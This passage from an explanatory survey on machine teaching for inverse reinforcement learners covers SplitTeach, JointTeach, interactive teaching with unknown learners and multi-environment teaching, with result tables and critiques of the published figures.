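Each learner receives the same demonstrations it would if taught alone, so it learns the right policy. With L learners, the teacher presents each shared pair once instead of L times. This reduces the effort by (L − 1) times the number of shared pairs, divided by the number of states.

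In the five-state example, the learner with γ = 0.9 needs (1, a) and (2, b), and the learner with γ = 0.01 needs (1, b) and (2, b). Teaching them separately takes four pairs, an effort of 4/5. With SplitTeach, the teacher shows (2, b) to both learners and then gives each its own pair for state 1, which takes three pairs, an effort of 3/5.

SplitTeach can waste effort in larger classes because it treats an example as shared only if every learner needs it. If 29 of 30 learners need an example, the teacher presents it 29 times. Lopes and Melo note in the 2019 version that the teacher can show such an example to everyone if it would only be redundant for the others. This is usually safe, although an extra correct example can sometimes change what a learner does in states the demonstrations leave out. The 2021 article also suggests dividing the class into groups, as Zhu and colleagues did for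 supervised learners.

In their simulations, Melo and Lopes use SplitTeach only if the learners' optimal policies differ. Otherwise, Melo and Lopes show every learner the demonstration that suits one of them. This can fail for the learners in the paper's Fact 2, because a demonstration that is sufficient for a learner with γ = 0.9 may leave a learner with γ = 0.1 following the wrong policy.

### JointTeach

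After a demonstration D, learner i adopts some policy, and Pᵢ(D) is the transition matrix under that policy. The policy's true value is (I − γᵢPᵢ(D))⁻¹r*. If vᵢ* is the best value that the learner could achieve under r*, its loss is

Lossᵢ(D) = ‖vᵢ* − (I − γᵢPᵢ(D))⁻¹r*‖,

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squares over all states. JointTeach minimises the sum of the squared losses over all learners.

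This problem is non-convex, so a method that improves the demonstration in small steps can get stuck at a local optimum. Melo and Lopes suggest starting the search from one learner's optimal values or from an average of the learners' values.

The five-state class has so few options that no search is necessary. The teacher should show (2, b) in any case and can add (1, a), (1, b) or nothing. The summed squared losses are about 0.0001 with (1, a), 51.8 with (1, b) and 13.0 with neither. JointTeach therefore adds (1, a), the demonstration that suits the patient learner.

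Melo and Lopes also describe a version for learners that solve their IRL problem only approximately. The teacher assumes that each learner's reward may be off by an error of a given size and minimises the losses under the worst errors of that size.

### Six simulated classes

Melo and Lopes tested both algorithms on six classes:

- **Toothbrushing:** one of two learners cannot hold the brush and the toothpaste at the same time.
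- **Addition:** one of two learners is likely to forget a carried digit unless it writes the digit down.
- **Random tasks:** two learners face randomly generated MDPs with 5 to 20 states and 3 to 5 actions.
- **Different γ:** this is the five-state class with γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.01.
- **Two routes:** a direct route to the goal is better for one learner and a longer route for the other, because their actions have different chances of success.
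- **Three learners:** this is the toothbrushing task with two restricted learners and one unrestricted learner.

The table gives averages over 100 runs. Individual teaching and SplitTeach caused no loss in any class. The last three columns give the loss from showing everyone learner A's demonstration, learner B's demonstration or the one that JointTeach chose. These three options took the same effort.

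| Class | Effort, individual | Effort, SplitTeach | Effort, one demonstration | Loss, A's | Loss, B's | Loss, JointTeach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toothbrushing | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 17.0 | 2.2 |
| Addition | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Random tasks | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 2.0 |
| Different γ | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 3.6 | 0.0 |
| Two routes | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.9 |
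| Three learners | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 5.2 | 11.0 | 3.0 |

SplitTeach reduced the effort in every class except the one with two routes, and almost halved it for addition. JointTeach did at least as well as the better of the other two shared demonstrations, and sometimes much better. In the two-route class, it found a compromise that scored 0.9, compared with 4.5 for either learner's own demonstration (lower is better).

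The article's commentary does not always match these numbers. It says that SplitTeach did not reduce effort in the addition and different-γ classes, but the table shows a fall from 1.3 to 0.7 in the first and from 0.8 to 0.6 in the second. The different-γ figures match the 4/5 and 3/5 worked out above, so the table is right for that class. The remark may be left over from the 2019 version, which reported no reduction in either class. The commentary also describes JointTeach as falling back on one learner's demonstration in the toothbrushing class, but its loss there was well below that of either demonstration. That description fits the addition and different-γ classes better.

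Some of the published numbers are doubtful. The task with two routes has three states, so a single pair should take an effort of 0.33. The two learners need different pairs, so individual teaching should take at least 0.67, not 0.3. The article's formula averages the loss over learners and states, which would give 0.72 for the second option in the different-γ class. The published 3.6 is the average over the two learners in state 1 alone.

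### Whose loss counts

In the different-γ class, absolute losses favour the patient learner's demonstration and relative losses favour the impatient learner's, as an earlier section showed. This difference outweighs almost any imbalance in the class. The table shows how many impatient learners would outweigh one patient learner under four measures of the loss in state 1. The second measure multiplies each value by 1 − γ, which turns a discounted total into an average reward per step.

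| Measure | Patient learner's loss from b | Impatient learner's loss from a | Impatient learners needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute loss | 7.2 | 0.0099 | 728 |
| Absolute loss × (1 − γ) | 0.72 | 0.0098 | 74 |
| Squared absolute loss (JointTeach) | 51.8 | 0.0001 | about 529,000 |
| Relative loss | 0.44 | 0.98 | 1 |

The appropriate measure depends partly on what γ means. If γ is a survival probability, absolute losses are the reward the learners can expect to miss. The impatient learner has a 1% chance of surviving to reach state 3, so a teacher who wants the class to collect as much reward as possible can reasonably ignore its preference for b. If γ is a planning shortcut and both learners have a true discount factor of 0.9, they both lose 7.2 by taking b, and the conflict disappears. If γ is a time preference, each learner's value is on its own scale, and the teacher has to decide how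 to weigh one learner's satisfaction against another's.

In that last case, adding a constant to the reward in every state can reverse the learners' ranking by relative loss, even though it changes no learner's behaviour. Adding 1 raises the patient learner's values by 10 and the impatient learner's by 1.01, so their relative losses change from 44% and 98% to 27% and 1%. A teacher can avoid this by dividing each loss by the difference between the learner's best and worst possible values. In state 1 the worst possible value under r* is zero, so this gives 44% and 98% with or without the added constant.

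Squaring the losses makes compromises more attractive, because it penalises one large loss more than several small ones. If the teacher leaves out state 1, both learners choose at random there, and each loses half as much as it would from the wrong action. Leaving it out is the best option under squared relative losses for any class with between 2 and 14 patient learners per impatient one, but it is never better than both alternatives when the losses are unsquared.

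### When the teacher does not know the learners

SplitTeach and JointTeach need exact models of the learners, which a teacher of people will not have. Melo, Guerra and Lopes (2018), in *Interactive Optimal Teaching with Unknown Learners*, measured how much a wrong model of the learner harms teaching in a much simpler problem, where the learner estimates the mean of a normal distribution from examples.

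Suppose the true mean is 4, and a pupil starts with a guess of 10 that counts as much as one example. A teacher who knows this can show −2, and the pupil averages 10 and −2 and gets 4. If the pupil's guess was really 12, the same example produces an estimate of 5. The teacher believes the lesson has succeeded and shows 4 from then on, so the error shrinks slowly, from 1 to 2/3, 1/2 and so on. An interactive teacher asks for the pupil's current estimate before each example and corrects for it. In Melo and colleagues' simulation, the interactive teacher needed 4 examples to reach the accuracy that the other teacher reached after 20, even though the pupil's answers were noisy.

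They then taught 62 engineering students to estimate the average rent of a one-bedroom flat in three unnamed American cities. The true averages were $500, $1,000 and $1,500. In each round, a student gave an estimate and then saw an example rent, for up to 30 rounds. One group had the interactive teacher, another saw random rents, and the third had a teacher that built a model from each student's first three answers and ignored the rest.

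After 8 rounds, the interactive group's errors were significantly smaller than those of the fixed-model group (p = 0.03) and the group with random rents (p < 0.001), and the differences were still significant after 30 rounds. The fixed-model group did only slightly better than the group that saw random examples, so a wrong model can remove most of the benefit of choosing examples carefully.

The interactive teacher did better partly because it exaggerated. If a student's estimate was too low, the teacher presented a made-up rent above the true average as if it were real. A teacher of inverse reinforcement learners has less freedom because it can demonstrate only optimal actions.

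In *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues (2019) studied teaching under this restriction. In each round, the teacher observes the learner's policy and shows a trajectory of the optimal policy. The learner compares the trajectory's discounted feature totals with the totals it expects from its own policy, starting from the same state. It then raises the weights of features with higher totals in the trajectory and lowers the others.

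OmniTeacher, the first algorithm from Kamalaruban and colleagues, uses the learner's current weights and update rule, along with the target weights, to pick the trajectory that will bring the learner's weights closest to the target. If the teacher could choose any feature totals, one example would be enough, as with the pupil who started at 10. For real trajectories, they prove that the distance to the target falls below ε after a number of rounds proportional to log(1/ε). The proof assumes that every round offers a trajectory that moves the weights almost directly towards the target.

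The second algorithm, BBoxTeacher, works without the learner's update rule and uses only a noisy estimate of the learner's policy. In a driving simulation it performed nearly as well as OmniTeacher, and both taught much faster than choosing demonstrations at random. According to *Curriculum Design for Teaching via Demonstrations* (2021), BBoxTeacher still needs the true reward function. That paper proposes a method that also works for learners choosing their own demonstrations without a teacher.

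To estimate the learner's policy, these methods may need many trajectories from every starting state. Zayanov, Melo and Lopes (2024), in *Interactively Teaching an Inverse Reinforcement Learner with Limited Feedback*, allow the teacher only one trajectory per round. Each round has three steps:

- The teacher asks the learner to act from the starting state where the teacher's estimate of its policy could be most wrong.
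- The teacher updates its estimate by fitting a reward to the learner's trajectory.
- The teacher shows the trajectory with the highest ratio of its probability under the optimal policy to its probability under the learner's estimated policy. This picks out behaviour that an expert would show and the learner would not.

They tested the method in the same kind of driving simulation, with 40 two-lane roads and rewards for avoiding cars, pedestrians, stones and grass. The table gives the average number of rounds before the learner's loss fell below each of three thresholds.

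| Teacher | Loss below 2 | Loss below 1 | Loss below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows random demonstrations | 16 | 36 | 96 |
| Sees one trajectory from a random starting state | 13 | 25 | 49 |
| Sees one trajectory from a chosen starting state | 8 | 19 | 46 |
| Knows the learner's policy exactly | 5 | 11 | 27 |

Choosing the starting state helped most early on and made little difference by the last threshold. Most of the later gain over random teaching came from choosing better demonstrations. Zayanov and colleagues also tried a teacher that used standard inference methods, which treat all the learner's trajectories as coming from one unchanging policy. It needed 31, 54 and 102 rounds, more than random teaching, because it kept relying on evidence about mistakes the learner had already corrected.

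The teacher in this experiment wrongly assumed that the learner planned ahead with γ = 0.99, when the learner actually judged each action only by the features of the next cell. The mistake did little harm because a driver in the simulation can choose either lane at each step, so its current choice never limits its later ones. The best action is always the one that leads to the better next cell, whatever the value of γ. Drivers with different discount factors could therefore share every demonstration, and the experiment does not show how well the method would work where γ matters.

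In such tasks, a teacher who sees a learner take b in state 1 may not be able to tell whether the learner is impatient or has learned the wrong reward, since behaviour alone does not always identify γ. These two learners need different lessons. Interaction also would not resolve a conflict within a class, but it could help the teacher decide which learners to teach separately. Melo and colleagues leave open how much one student's answers reveal about the others.

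### Demonstrations for people

A person learns most from watching a robot when it does something they didn't expect. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) describes an algorithm that chooses demonstrations on this basis. It samples beliefs that a person might hold about the robot's reward weights, works out which behaviour someone with each belief would expect, and picks the demonstration that would teach such a person the most.

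The algorithm also controls the order of the lesson. It starts with demonstrations that reveal trade-offs between only two features, and adds further features once the remaining simpler demonstrations would teach the person nothing new.

In a mixed class, the most informative demonstration would differ from person to person even if everyone needed to learn the same policy. Seeing the robot take action a in state 1 teaches something to a person who expects it to be impatient, but nothing to a person who expects it to be patient. Jayaraman, Simmons and colleagues apply machine teaching to diverse groups of people in *Understanding Robot Minds*, which *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* cites as related work.

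### Teaching in several environments

The methods described so far teach a learner in the environment where it will act. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues let the teacher choose the environments as well. They consider a single learner with a fixed discount factor and a reward linear in known features.

Their main theorem shows why one environment may not be enough. Each pair of trajectories in environment M₁ has a difference in discounted feature totals. Let V₁ be the set of all weighted sums of these differences, and define V₂ the same way for environment M₂. If V₂ contains a direction missing from V₁, some wrong reward weights fit all possible feedback in M₁ but conflict with feedback in M₂.

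The proof uses a direction u that is perpendicular to everything in V₁ but not to everything in V₂. Adding a multiple of u to the true weights changes no comparison in M₁, but a large enough multiple reverses a comparison in M₂. In the simplest case, M₁ contains no sand, so feedback there cannot show how much the agent should avoid sand.

Larian and colleagues tested demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops separately in a small grid, with budgets of 1 to 20 queries. Demonstrations ruled out more reward weights than the other types of feedback at every budget, because each demonstration implies that the chosen actions are better than all the alternatives. By 15 queries, comparisons ruled out almost as many. With unlimited feedback, comparisons are the most informative because they can also rank two suboptimal trajectories.

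The HSCOT algorithm extends Brown and Niekum's set-cover method. It first lists every inequality that feedback in any training environment could impose on the weights. It then repeatedly adds the environment that covers the most remaining inequalities, until all are covered, and chooses feedback within those environments in the same greedy way.

One experiment compared HSCOT with feedback chosen uniformly at random, using the same number of queries. It used 50 grids of 36 cells each and 50 mazes with lava, and held back a fifth of each for evaluation. Regret is the value the learner loses by following its inferred reward instead of the true one. With HSCOT, regret was zero in the held-out grids for every kind of feedback and near zero in the held-out mazes. Random teaching left higher regret in both. HSCOT also used fewer environments, such as 4.3 instead of 5.2 for demonstrations in the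 grids and 12 instead of 15 for emergency stops in the mazes.

Emergency stops were less reliable than the averages suggest. In an appendix that maps all 50 mazes, mean regret is zero for the other three kinds of feedback but 0.188 for emergency stops, with high regret in several training mazes. Random choice is the only baseline, so the experiments show that choosing feedback carefully helps, but not how much of the benefit comes from choosing environments first.

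Teaching in other environments might also solve the problem of mixed discount factors. The teacher would convey the reward r* in environments where all the learners should act alike, and each learner would then work out its own policy for the original task. Neither Larian and colleagues nor Melo and Lopes test this inference.

One-step choices between absorbing states are suitable, because the best option is the same at every γ. Choices between certain outcomes reveal only which reward is larger. To show how much larger, the teacher can include gambles. Suppose states 2 to 5 of the five-state example are all absorbing in the new environments and keep their rewards. The teacher shows four choices:

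| Certain option | Gamble | Best choice under r* | What every learner infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 3 | 51% state 5, 49% state 4 | Gamble | 0.51r(5) + 0.49r(4) > r(3) |
| State 3 | 49% state 5, 51% state 4 | State 3 | r(3) > 0.49r(5) + 0.51r(4) |
| State 2 | 1% state 5, 99% state 4 | Gamble | 0.01r(5) + 0.99r(4) > r(2) |
| State 4 | 1% state 5, 99% state 2 | Gamble | 0.01r(5) + 0.99r(2) > r(4) |

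The first two rows imply that r(5) is greater than r(4). Since the scale and the constant are arbitrary, we can set r(4) = 0 and r(5) = 2. Then r(3) must be between 0.98 and 1.02, and r(2) must be within about 0.02 of zero. In the original task, a learner prefers a in state 1 if (1 − γ)r(2) + γr(5) is greater than r(3). With these rewards, learners with γ above 0.52 take a in state 1, those with γ below 0.48 take b, and all of them take b in state 2. Gambles with odds closer to even would narrow the gap around ½.

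Four gambles shown to both learners would teach the patient and the impatient one, which no demonstration in the original task can do. SplitTeach needs only three pairs for these two learners, but it needs another pair for each additional learner. For thirty learners it would need 31 pairs, while the same four gambles would still be enough unless some learner's γ was close to ½.

The method requires the learners to infer one reward that fits all the environments and then use it in the original task. Melo and Lopes's learner would need changes to do this, because it solves for the values in a single MDP. The teacher must also be able to set up the gambles, and the learners must treat each state's reward as the same in every environment.

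Comparisons between trajectories would not work as well. If a teacher tells the class that going from state 1 to state 5 is better than going to state 3, this is true only for learners with γ above ½. Staying in state 5 forever is better than staying in state 3 forever for every learner, but this comparison does not show whether state 5 is worth twice as much or a hundred times as much. The gambles show the ratio because they vary the probability of a reward without changing when it arrives.
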